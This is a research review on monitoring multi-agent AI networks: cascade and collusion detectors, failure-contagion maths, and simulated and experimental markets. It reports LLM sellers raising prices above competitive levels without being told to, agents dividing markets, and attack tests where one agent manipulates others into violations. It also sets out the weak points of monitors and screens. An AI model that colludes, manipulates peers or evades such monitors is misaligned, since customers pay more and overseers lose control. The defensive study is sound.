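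A monitor can't run such tests on every possible group, because a network of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. The graph could narrow the search to groups that already work together often, which is probably the best argument for community detection here. But the paper reports no test of this idea, and the Moltbook figures describe who interacted with whom, not what the groups could do. The graph may also omit people, who Tomašev and colleagues expect might supply some of a group's missing skills.

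### Concentration with harmless causes

In the five-agent graph, both methods pick out a legitimate division of labour. The 2-core is the team that wrote the financial report, and that team also passes the joint-ability test because none of its members could have written the report alone.

An orchestrator is central by design. If one agent directs nine others that never contact each other, its degree centrality is 1 and every route between the others runs through it. An agent that had captured the network would have the same scores. A search tool that 90 of 100 agents call will also appear as a hub, though they may call it because it is the best one available.

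Hubs can form even when nobody designs them. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), one language-model agent at a time wrote a paragraph to persuade another to work with it on answering questions. Each knew the other's role and model, and the second agent decided whether to accept. As the network grew, a few agents gained far more links than they would have in a random network. A monitor that used a random graph as its baseline would therefore flag hubs as suspicious almost everywhere.

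A better method is to compare the network with its own design and history. The operator can list the expected hubs and the normal range for each, then investigate departures from it. Nine links would be normal for the orchestrator, but payments from agents in another company would not. For the search tool, it is useful to know who controls it and how quickly its users could switch to another, which the Financial Stability Board also suggests measuring for AI suppliers. If the tool fails, 90 agents lose it, even if it became popular for innocent reasons.

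### Combining the graph with the messages

Because harmful and harmless groups can have the same shape, some researchers have added the content of messages. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic–Geometric Co-evolution*, look for bottlenecks and redundant exchanges before any message is openly harmful. Their measure of shape is Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the neighbours of two linked agents:

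κ(i, j) = 1 − W(i, j) ÷ d(i, j)

Here d is the number of steps between agents i and j. W is the average distance that a pile of sand spread over i's neighbours would have to travel to match the same amount spread over j's neighbours.

Suppose i and j are linked and each has two other neighbours, with all links equally strong and direction ignored. If they share both of those neighbours, only the third of the sand on j has to move, by one step to i, so W is 1/3 and the curvature is about +0.67. This indicates redundancy, which might be an echo chamber. If they share neither, and the link between them is the only connection between the two sides, the link is a bottleneck. W is then 5/3 and the curvature is about −0.67.

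The detector repeats these steps in every round of conversation:

1. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It draws weighted arrows between agents. An arrow is stronger if the sender's message resembles the receiver's previous one, and weaker if a language model finds the message's wording improbable.
3. It calculates the curvature of each link.
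4. It predicts the next embeddings and curvatures, using a model that the researchers trained only on harmless runs.
5. It adds up the prediction errors for both and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

The detector looks for changes in the structure of a group's communication and the meaning of its messages that don't fit the way harmless teams develop, so a dense group or an odd message doesn't have to trigger an alarm by itself.

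Luo and colleagues tested it on teams of 12 to 15 agents, with about 2,000 normal runs and 2,000 risky ones. In the attacks, an agent gradually influenced the others with fluent messages that at first contained no open violation. The researchers also tested failures without an attacker, caused by problems such as limited memory, slow responses and overloaded roles. Lead time is the number of rounds between the alarm and the first explicit violation.

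| Detector | AUROC, attacks | AUROC, other failures | Lead time, attacks | Lead time, other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message content only | 0.71 | 0.62 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Curvature only | 0.77 | 0.69 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Graph neural network without curvature | 0.75 | 0.77 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Combined method | 0.88 | 0.83 | 10.2 | 3.4 |

The combination clearly did best, and curvature contributed a good deal to it. Removing curvature from the full method lowered AUROC from 0.88 to 0.75, while removing message content instead lowered it to 0.79. Curvature alone raised false alarms on 32% of harmless stretches of conversation with high curvature, such as intense collaboration, compared with 7% for the combination.

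The lead times are harder to interpret. In the attacks, the content-only detector gave 5.8 rounds of warning, and the combination added 4.4. Luo and colleagues ignore alarms before the attack begins when they calculate lead time, so a detector that sounded constantly would get the best possible score. The paper does not give an overall false-alarm rate alongside these figures. For failures without an attacker, it reports a lead time of 3.4 rounds but no explicit violations. Its definition of lead time requires a violation, so it is unclear what the 3.4 rounds measure.

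All the runs were synthetic, and nobody knows whether the results would hold for thousands of agents owned by different firms. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may not capture real delays or human involvement, and that local curvature could miss a change in the overall shape of a large network. They propose identifying the agent that started the trouble from the links with the largest errors, but don't report how often this works.

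A monitor would also need the message text, or at least its embeddings, to calculate curvature this way. If firms pooled only pseudonyms, times and amounts, the monitor would have to draw the arrows from the number of messages or payments, which Luo and colleagues did not test. Firms could compute the embeddings themselves and share those, but an embedding may reveal part of the message it came from.

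## How can a monitor tell that a failure is likely to spread?

Suppose twenty agents in a network make the same mistake within a minute. They may all run on a model that has just received a faulty update, or one agent may have made the mistake first and passed it to the others. The logs could look much the same in both cases, but cutting the links between agents helps only in the second, because in the first every agent already has the fault. A monitor therefore needs to measure how strongly the agents' failures are correlated and how many more each failure causes.

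### Why adding agents may not reduce the risk

Let each of N agents have a loss with variance s², which measures how widely the loss varies around its average. Let r be the correlation between the losses of any two agents, where 0 means that the losses are unrelated and 1 means that they move together exactly. The variance of the average loss follows in three steps:

1. The variance of the total loss is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of agents.
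2. Each variance is s² and each covariance is rs², so the total has a variance of Ns² + N(N − 1)rs².
3. The average is the total divided by N, so its variance is the total's variance divided by N²:

variance of the average loss = s²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r)

With 100 independent agents, the variance of the average error is 0.01s². With 100 agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.307s², about thirty times as much and roughly the same as for 3.3 independent agents. Adding agents shrinks only the part that depends on 1/N, so at this correlation the variance never falls below 0.3s².

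Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a preprint by an independent researcher, estimates the correlation for agents that manage people's investments:

r = (1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from individual clients' circumstances, c is the correlation between different providers' models, and H is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the providers on a scale from 0 to 1. Kohli takes c = 0.48 from experiments by Ross and colleagues with language-model traders. H is 0.66, from figures for September 2026 in which one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use. If h is 0.4, r is about 0.49, and millions of agents behave like about two independent investors. If the market were divided among very many small providers, the agents would still behave like only 3.5 investors, because different companies' models tend to agree. The result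 depends heavily on h, which is an assumption. If h were 0.8, the agents would behave like about six investors.

Variance describes the whole range of outcomes, but a supervisor usually cares most about the bad ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, therefore uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. In its example, an agent does 0.15 units of harm on average in ordinary operation. In 3% of episodes, a shock to the shared model adds 1 unit to every agent's harm. The expected harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.18.

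In a very large fleet the ordinary harm averages out to 0.15 in every episode, so the worst 5% of episodes must include all those with a shock. These make up three-fifths of the worst 5%, and the expected shortfall is therefore 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75, more than four times the expected harm. In general:

expected shortfall → average ordinary harm + (size of shock × probability of shock) ÷ (share of episodes counted as worst)

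This holds as long as the shock is no more common than the worst episodes counted. As the operator adds agents, the fleet's expected shortfall would fall toward 0.15 without a shock, but it stays near 0.75 with one. Nagaraj and Lee call all their numbers illustrative, and nobody has measured the probability of such a shock for real agents. They point out that an operator may have seen only one fleet-wide event in its history, or none.

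### How many failures does one failure cause?

The branching ratio, b, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly triggers. The first failure triggers b others on average, those trigger b² more, and so on. If b is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − b)

The total is 5 when b is 0.8 and 20 when b is 0.95, so a small increase in b can quadruple the expected damage. When b reaches 1, the total has no limit, and a cascade may continue until no unaffected agents remain.

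The total also varies widely around its average. If the number of failures that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, then at b = 0.8 about 45% of first failures trigger no others. The standard deviation of the total number of failures is 10, twice its mean. So an operator who has seen a few failures stop early can't conclude that the network is safe.

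### Estimating the branching ratio from the log

If each record shows what caused a failure, the monitor can simply count. When 60 of 100 failures had an earlier failure as their direct cause, b is about 0.6. But most logs record only when a failure happened. A Hawkes process, also called a self-exciting process, estimates b from those times. It assumes that failures occur at some basic rate and that each one temporarily raises the rate of others:

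rate at time t = μ + b × [g(t − t₁) + g(t − t₂) + …]

Here μ is the rate of spontaneous failures, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of past failures. The function g describes how long a failure takes to trigger another, and the area under it is 1, so each failure triggers b further failures on average.

Suppose that μ is one failure an hour, b is 0.6 and the average delay is ten minutes, with short delays more likely than long ones. A failure immediately raises the rate from 1 to 4.6 an hour, and ten minutes later the rate has fallen to about 2.3. If a second failure occurs then, the chance that the first one triggered it is 1.3/2.3, or about 57%. In the long run the network has μ ÷ (1 − b) = 2.5 failures an hour, 1 spontaneous and 1.5 triggered.

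To find b in practice, software tries different values of μ, b and the delay, and keeps the set that makes the recorded times most probable. The score that it maximises is the log-likelihood:

sum of log(rate) at each failure − total area under the rate curve

The first part rewards a high rate when failures occurred, and the second penalises a high rate when none did. If the failures come in bursts, the best fit will have a high b, because a steady rate can't fit both the bursts and the gaps between them.

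Nagaraj and Lee use a separate branching ratio for each pair of agents and arrange the ratios in a matrix. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is a single number that measures how failures grow from one round to the next, and cascades die out if it is below 1. The average ratio can be below 1 even when cascades can keep growing in part of the network. If failures in one group trigger 1.2 others within the group, and failures in a separate group trigger only 0.2, the simple average is 0.7, but the largest eigenvalue is 1.2, so a cascade in the first group can keep growing. A network of 1,000 agents has a million such ratios, too many to estimate from rare failures, so a monitor would probably have to group agents by model, owner or task.

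The method's main weakness is that a common cause can look like contagion. If a provider's outage stops 40 agents within a minute, the log contains a dense burst of failures, and a simple Hawkes model will fit a high b even if no agent affected another. A busy hour every morning can have the same effect. Nagaraj and Lee accept that totals alone can't separate the two mechanisms. A monitor can use the interaction graph to check whether agents on the same model also failed when they had no contact with the first one. The operator can also vary which agents may contact each other and see whether the bursts change. The log needs precise timestamps too, because agents that respond in milliseconds will appear to fail simultaneously if it records only seconds.

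### When a local failure becomes a general one

Nagaraj and Lee also work out how far an outbreak can reach in a large fleet whose links are random. If each agent has ten links on average and a compromise crosses each link with a probability of 20%, b is 10 × 0.2 = 2. Below a b of 1, an outbreak affects only a handful of agents. Above 1, it may still die out early, but if it takes hold it reaches a share S of the fleet, where

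S = 1 − e^(−bS)

At b = 1.2 the share is 31%, at 1.6 it is 64%, and at 2 it is about 80%. Simulations with 4,000 agents closely match these values, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real agents behave this way. Real networks also tend to have hubs, from which a failure can spread along many links, so a calculation based on the average number of links could underestimate the risk.

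Mixed models help because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. If mixing cut the probability of transmission from 20% to 8%, the branching ratio b would fall from 2 to 0.8 and large outbreaks would stop. In the paper's theorem, mixed models lower the branching ratio while the threshold stays at 1. The abstract states that mixed models and segmentation "lower the threshold", which could be misread as meaning that they make outbreaks easier.

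Segmentation divides the fleet into groups with no links between them, and its effect in the paper depends on whether agents replace the links they lose. One calculation in effect assumes that they replace them all with links inside their own segment. Then b stays at 2 within each segment, and four segments limit an outbreak from one starting point to 20% of the fleet instead of 80%. In the other calculation, agents don't replace the lost links, so four segments reduce b from 2 to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. An operator should measure b again after segmenting, because agents may find new partners within their segment. An attacker can also get around the 20% limit by starting an outbreak in every segment at once.

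### Persuasion and deference

A failure can also spread through a conversation between agents without any technical fault. A compromised agent might ask another to make a payment and give a plausible reason, and the second agent would then use its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to the branching ratio:

b = technical links × probability of transmission + conversational links × probability of acceptance

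If the technical part is 0.8 and the conversational part is 0.4, each looks safe alone, but the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. Adding the parts assumes that an agent that has been talked into a harmful act can then pass on both the technical compromise and the false request. If it can pass on only the request, the larger of the two parts determines whether the failure spreads, and this fleet would be safe. The authors recommend using the sum because it is more cautious. Separating the agents' credentials and tools doesn't reduce the conversational part. Controls that do include limiting who may contact whom and ensuring that a request from another agent doesn't carry a person's authority.

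Agents can also copy each other without being asked. Nagaraj and Lee call the strength of this tendency responsiveness and represent it by a number between 0 and 1, written here as d (λ in their paper). Each agent's harm includes d times the average harm of the others, which multiplies the fleet's average by 1 ÷ (1 − d). At d = 0.6, the expected shortfall in the earlier example rises from 0.75 to 1.875. If d is constant, copying only amplifies other risks. In a large fleet with no common shock, it raises the average harm but doesn't make some episodes much worse than others.

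The result changes if agents defer more under stress. In another example, every agent runs on a different model, and d is 0.1 in normal conditions but 0.6 in the 3% of episodes that are stressful. The expected harm is 0.173 and the expected shortfall is 0.292, however large the fleet. Using different models doesn't help here, because the agents all copy one another more at the same time. Dividing them into groups that face independent sources of stress narrows the gap between the two figures, but slowly, from 0.119 with one group to 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64. A market-wide panic would reach every group, so their stress would not be independent.

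Nagaraj and Lee suggest a way to detect that a monitor has missed such a channel. The operator estimates the fleet's risk once from its design, using what each agent can do and how well controls contain it, and again from observable quantities such as provider concentration and the time between human checks. In simulated data, the observable quantities explained 95% of the variation in risk when they covered all the causes, but only 53% when the data included a hidden cause. A large gap between the two estimates shows that the monitor is missing something but doesn't identify it.

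### A test in a simulated market

Kohli's study tests which measurements would have predicted trouble in a simulated market with both a shared influence and feedback between agents. It simulates thousands of clients whose agents form a view of the market, choose investments, run a risk check and trade. The simulation uses 8,312 days of actual returns for 20 large American companies, from 1990 to 2022, along with measured figures for chatbot use, agreement between models and market turnover.

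Half of the simulated agents cut their holdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after losing 15%. Some agents follow both rules. The rules protect individual clients, but when many agents sell at once, prices fall, which can trigger more selling. Kohli measures how far the agents' own trading lowers prices over five days, and reports the fall that is exceeded in only 1% of periods. This fall is 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% when they manage 5%, and 2.16% when they manage 15%. These falls are 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those an automated adviser would cause if it had the same views but reviewed each client once a month.

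The fragility index is meant to predict these falls from data that a supervisor could collect:

fragility index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √q ÷ (1 − k)

Y describes how strongly prices react to trades, σ is the market's daily volatility, and q is the standard deviation of the agents' combined net trades as a share of daily volume. The last term, k, is the branching ratio of price falls, which is the size of the further fall caused by the agents' selling, relative to the original fall. A supervisor could estimate k by multiplying two slopes, one for how prices respond to the agents' trades and one for how the agents' trades respond to the previous day's prices.

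Kohli created 240 artificial markets with widely varying settings, calculated each measure from the first half of a five-year run, and used it to predict the severe falls in the second half. The table gives the results for the 80 markets that Kohli had not used to fit the predictions.

| Measure | Variation in later falls explained |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% |
| Fragility index without k | 56% |
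| Variability of the agents' combined trades | 35% |
| Agents' share of the market | 23% |
| Correlation of the agents' views | 12% |
| Correlation of the agents' trades | 1% |
| Concentration of model providers | None |

The index did best by a wide margin, but the branching ratio contributed nothing to that. In most of these markets, each extra trade moves the price less than the one before, so feedback stays weak. The test therefore supports measuring how much agents trade together, but doesn't show that k would give warning in a market close to its threshold. The 12% for correlated views is misleading, because more similar views tended to go with *smaller* falls.

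Provider concentration predicted nothing because similar views mostly led agents to sell some shares and buy others. Market-wide falls came from the automatic rules that made many agents reduce their overall shareholdings at once. Concentration did matter when Kohli fed false information to one provider's agents. The resulting fall was 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, but 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers.

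The measures that reduced the severe falls also acted on the agents' trading rules. Giving agents different thresholds and risk settings cut the falls by 52%, spreading trades over five days cut them by 24%, and limiting trading when the agents' combined orders became large cut them by 35%. All three together cut them by 63% with no measurable cost to clients. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones made no detectable difference. Kohli also found that varied settings worked much better against selling triggered by volatility, while slower trading worked better against selling triggered by losses.

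Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any one model. Kohli's results suggest that this would protect against a faulty model but not against different models following the same rule, so a register of agents should record their automatic rules as well as their models. The combined measures cut severe falls by 59% to 70% in all 14 variations of the simulation, but the variations share one design. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the simulation leaves out traders who might profit by buying when the agents sell. Nobody has real data on such trading at scale to check the results against.

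### Measuring correlation without pooling client data

Kohli's method for measuring correlation needs only totals. It works as follows:

1. Each platform rescales every client's net trades so that they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. It limits extreme values and adds up its clients' figures for the day.
3. The platforms combine their totals by secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the overall sum but not the figures that went into it.
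4. The system adds random noise, so that the result reveals almost nothing about whether any particular client took part.
5. The supervisor squares each day's sum, averages the squares over many days and subtracts the known effect of the noise.

The result of the last step, T, equals N + N(N − 1)r. This is the earlier variance formula with s² equal to 1, before the division by N². With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.3, T is 3,070. The supervisor, who knows N, can solve for r or calculate the number of independent agents as N² ÷ T, which is again 3.3.

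The noise hardly matters in a large population, because correlated trades add up while the noise stays the same size. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting that Kohli tested, the median error was 0.2%. The noise caused more trouble when the totals were used to trigger the trading limit. Under the same conditions, the limit applied on 23 more days in every 100 than it would have without noise. This problem disappeared with a million clients.

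This partly solves the problem that no company sees the whole network, but it still depends on platforms reporting honestly and doesn't show which agents are moving together. It is also most accurate for a quantity that was almost useless for prediction in Kohli's test. The same system can carry the agents' combined trades in dollars, which the fragility index needs, and that may be its more valuable use.

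### Rising correlation and slower recovery

A rise in correlation within one network might be a warning even if the level of correlation predicts little. Kohli's test doesn't settle this because it compares different markets. But correlation may rise only once trouble has begun. In the stock returns that Kohli used, the average correlation between companies was 0.18 in calm periods and 0.48 in stressed ones, and correlation between agents may follow the same pattern. Volatility is even less informative. In one ten-year simulation, it was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

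Slower recovery has a better theoretical basis as an early warning. After n rounds of a cascade, the expected number of new failures is bⁿ. It falls below 1% of its starting level after 7 rounds if b is 0.5, 21 rounds if b is 0.8 and 90 rounds if b is 0.95. A network that takes longer and longer to return to normal after small failures may therefore be approaching the threshold, even if none of the failures was serious. Operators could test this by introducing small, harmless errors and timing how long they last. However, slower recovery would not warn of a faulty model update, and it may also have ordinary causes, such as a backlog in human review. Kohli did not test recovery time.

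### What real language-model agents do

Experiments with real models provide some evidence on correlation and copying, but don't measure how many failures one failure triggers. Kohli cites Ross and colleagues, who found that language-model traders behave alike and that the correlation rises with the models' capability. Kohli also cites Chen and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' judgements of market sentiment. As models become more capable, each could therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of them with other models.

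The type of agent also matters. In an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), researcher Sophia Kazinnik describes an experiment that compared language models with agents using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. She considers language models safer for financial stability because they stayed closer to what economic theory recommends and didn't overreact. A branching ratio measured with one type of agent may therefore be wrong after an operator switches to another.

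The best evidence on deference comes from a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee, described by Nagaraj and Lee. Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat a classic experiment on financial professionals, in which each participant has some private information and can also see what others have done. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people. Cascades, in which participants ignore their own information and copy the crowd, occurred in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of people's decisions.

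When Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise profit, the models began to copy others when copying was profitable, though they missed most of those opportunities and also copied more often when it was unprofitable. The researchers then reversed the usual colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, while giving the correct probabilities in full. About a quarter of the decisions became outright errors. Nagaraj and Lee treat this as a sign that the way information is presented can persuade agents, but it is weak evidence of contagion because the confusing signal came from the experimenters, not from another agent.

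An operator should therefore measure deference again whenever it changes its agents' instructions. No experiment has yet tested whether agents defer more under stress, the assumption behind the most worrying of Nagaraj and Lee's results. They suggest repeating the herding experiment with shorter deadlines, conflicting evidence or a larger penalty for being wrong alone, and comparing how often the agents copy one another in each condition.

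## How can collusion be detected from prices, bids and trades?

Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging a message if each expects the others to punish a price cut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers each earn 0.20 per period at the price a monopolist would choose, 2.05, and 0.08 at the competitive price, which they would reach if each acted independently. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that period. If the others then drop to the competitive price for two periods, that seller earns 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.50 over the three periods, compared with 0.60 if it had left its price alone. One period of punishment would be too short to make the cut unprofitable, because the seller would earn 0.42 over two periods instead of 0.40.

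Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn such punishments by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how much long-run profit it expects from each possible price, given the prices that all sellers charged recently. After each period it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this period + δ × best value available next period)

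Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest value, but sometimes picks one at random to gather information. If a price cut brings a good profit today but leads the rival to charge a low price tomorrow, the last term is low, and the program gradually learns to value the cut less.

Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. When one of them cut its price, the punishment was temporary, and prices gradually returned to their earlier level. Groups of three or four sellers colluded less than pairs did, but still substantially. The programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, which led critics to doubt that this would happen in real markets.

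Calvano and colleagues warn that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to find a better strategy. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory of past prices restricted their output even more than programs with one, although without a memory they could not have been punishing each other.

### The profit gain

Researchers usually measure the degree of collusion by the profit gain:

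profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If sellers earn 17, and would earn 10 under competition and 20 as a monopoly, the profit gain is (17 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.7. A value of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. A negative value can mean that prices are below the competitive level, or so far above the monopoly level that customers have left, so a monitor should look at prices as well as profits.

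### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market and told each to maximise its long-run profit. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, and kept notes for the next period, but could not communicate. The researchers ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each of two instructions. In one they stressed that agents should not undermine profitability, and in the other they mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both. Profits were close to those of a monopoly with the first instruction, and the average profit with the second corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.55.

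In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first instruction. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives a profit gain of 0.43. GPT-5.2 therefore colluded less than GPT-4 had, but it still raised prices without being told to.

The effect also appeared in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, so under competition each should have bid the item's full value and earned nothing. The average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the agents were told that lower bids mean lower payments, compared with 0.6% when they were told that higher bids win more often.

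Lee tested markets in which sellers run on different models. Each of 11 combinations of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models played 20 markets of 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33. Lee counted a market as settled if prices changed in no more than five of the last 50 periods.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Settled markets, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
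| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The four GPT agents had the lowest profit gain and the highest prices. Their prices drifted far above the monopoly level and never settled, so customers paid more than a successful cartel would have charged. Across all combinations, the average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, but the difference was not significant. An operator can't assume that mixing models will prevent collusion.

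Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. The study used each provider's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, so the results should not be read as a ranking of companies. Lee's GPT-5 nano agents earned less on average than they would have under competition, while the GPT-5.2 agents of Fish and colleagues earned more.

The high prices in Lee's markets also seem to depend less on punishment than those in Calvano and colleagues' study. Claude and Gemini agents started with high prices, lowered them during the first 30 periods and then mostly stopped reacting to rivals. When a rival newly undercut them after that, Claude agents lowered their own price only 18% of the time and Gemini agents only 22%. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed fixed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. Under the stricter definition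 of collusion, which requires punishment, sellers in some of these markets may not have been colluding, though their customers still overpaid.

### When sellers divide the market

Agents can also collude by dividing products between them. *Institutional AI* builds on an experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms choose how much of two products to make. Each firm can make one product for 40 and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. The study measures how concentrated each product's sales are and how much each firm specialises, calculated as the standard deviation of the firm's output across the products divided by its average. It compares both measures with the values expected if the firms chose independently. Without any controls, half of 90 runs with newer models reached the study's most severe level of collusion.

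Under the published parameters, each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. Independent firms would each make about 47 units of the product that costs them less to make and 27 of the other, so some specialisation is normal. Lin and colleagues frequently saw splits of about 80 and 5. If those figures are units, specialisation rises from 0.27 to 0.88, which counts as severe. But each product's total output also rises, from about 73 to 85, so its price falls from 63.3 to 57.5, and each firm earns almost exactly what it would under competition. Firms can therefore divide a market without overcharging anyone, at least for a while, so a monitor should check prices before it treats specialisation as harm.

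*Institutional AI* also ran a live detector based on fixed rules and publicly visible quantities. It checked for firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, unusually small differences between firms that persisted, and high concentration and specialisation. When firms were fined based on its findings, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Concentration and specialisation were used both to trigger the fines and to score the result, so the drop is better evidence that firms responded to these metrics than that customers benefited.

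### The missing benchmark

In a simulation, researchers know the competitive profit because they set the rules for demand and costs. In a real market, a monitor sees prices and perhaps sales, so it has to estimate what each sale cost the seller and how many customers would have left at other prices. Errors in these estimates greatly change the calculated profit gain. In the earlier example, the observed profit was 17 and the competitive profit was 10, which gave a profit gain of 0.7. If the competitive profit were 14, the gain would be 0.5, and if it were 17, there would be no sign of collusion.

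The benchmark also depends on the number of independent sellers. In Lee's market, the competitive price is about 1.47 with two sellers and 1.33 with four. With four sellers, a price of 1.47 is therefore about a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The monitor needs to know who owns each agent to choose the right benchmark.

An alternative is to compare similar markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Stations in the same region pay similar wholesale prices, so a change in costs would not easily explain the difference. This method needs markets without the software, which may be hard to find once most sellers use agents. Prices can also rise without collusion. Lee cites Brown and MacKay, who found that all sellers'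 prices rise when some adopt faster pricing technology than others.

### Screens

When authorities lack a reliable benchmark, they often use screens, which are statistical tests that flag suspicious patterns for closer investigation. The main screens need different data, and the patterns each one flags can also arise without collusion.

| Screen | Suspicious pattern | Data needed | Innocent explanations |
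|---|---|---|---|
| Price variance | Prices barely move | Each seller's prices over time | Steady costs; competition that has settled; sellers that share a model |
| Response to costs | Prices don't follow costs as they would under competition | Prices and costs over time | Long contracts; old stock; software that rarely changes prices |
| Bid rotation | Bidders take turns winning | All bids, including losing ones, with names and contract sizes | The last winner is too busy to bid low |
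| Circular trades | Money returns to where it started | Payer, payee, time and amount, with consistent names | Refunds; firms that supply one another |
| Bidder networks | The same group keeps meeting in auctions and bids weakly | The bidders and bids for every contract | Few firms have the right skills or serve the area |

**Price variance.** Lee's results allow a rough test of a price-variance screen, although Lee did not test any screen. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever prices settle. Prices or profits were clearly above the competitive level in 68 of the 80 markets where all sellers used the same model. The alarm would have caught 42 to 48 of these, a recall of 62% to 71%, and would have missed every overpriced GPT market. It would also have sounded in 4 to 10 of the other 12 markets, because some DeepSeek agents undercut each other until they reached a stable, competitive price.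 These are ranges because the totals don't show which DeepSeek markets settled. The false-alarm rate is at least 33%, so stable prices are too weak a sign to use alone.

A monitor could test for collusion by measuring how much of a shared cost increase sellers pass on to customers. In Lee's market, if every seller's cost rose from 1.00 to 1.10, the competitive price would rise by almost the full 0.10. The monopoly price would rise by only about 0.025, because a monopolist there has already raised the price so far that further increases drive many customers away. These figures depend on Lee's demand formula, and with some other forms of demand a monopolist would pass on more than the whole increase. Lee also kept costs fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how language models respond when costs change. A marketplace could find out by changing its fees for randomly selected products. It would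 then know the change in costs without seeing sellers' accounts.

**Bid rotation.** If four bidders were equally likely to win each contract, the chance that they would take turns in a fixed order through 12 contracts is about 1 in 700,000. A monitor that checked a million such groups should still expect one or two of these sequences by luck. Firms may also take turns without colluding, because a firm that has just won may bid high when it has no spare capacity. The monitor can test this explanation by looking at bids made after the last winner had finished its work. If that firm still bid too high to win, lack of capacity is no longer a good explanation.

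The best evidence on accuracy comes from public contracts. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) summarises several studies that trained classifiers on known cartels. García Rodríguez and colleagues found that bid distributions and rotation patterns reliably separated collusive from competitive auctions. Huber and colleagues found that classifiers trained in one country worked well in others, and Wallimann and colleagues developed screens that remain useful when only some bidders collude. All of these classifiers were trained on human cartels, and AI agents may leave different traces. For example, the auction agents of Fish and colleagues could profit by both bidding low, which a test for rotation isn't designed to catch.

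A monitor can look for circular trades by following each payment forward in time and keeping the paths that bring most of the money back to the first payer. In the earlier example of three agents that faked sales to one another, $297 in sales left their balances almost unchanged. To judge whether a network contains too many loops, the monitor can compare its count with the number that remain after shuffling the receivers at random, while keeping each agent's number of payments the same. This baseline is probably too low, because agents with a real business relationship also trade in both directions. The studies that Idowu and colleagues summarise cover electricity bids, public contracts and companies' public statements, so they don't show how accurate this screen would be for agents.

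**Bidder networks.** The monitor links two agents whenever they bid for the same contract and looks for dense groups, using the methods described earlier for interaction graphs. A group of specialists will look the same as a cartel in this graph, so the monitor then has to compare the group's winning bids with those for similar contracts that attracted the same number of bidders. The number has to match because an additional bidder tends to lower the price even without collusion.

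### Same model or same costs?

Agents' prices can match or move together without collusion. Sellers that face the same costs often change prices together, and sellers that run on the same model may choose identical prices without reacting to each other. In Lee's experiment, every Claude agent opened at 2.50 and every Gemini agent at 3.00, in all 220 cases for each model, before seeing any rival's price.

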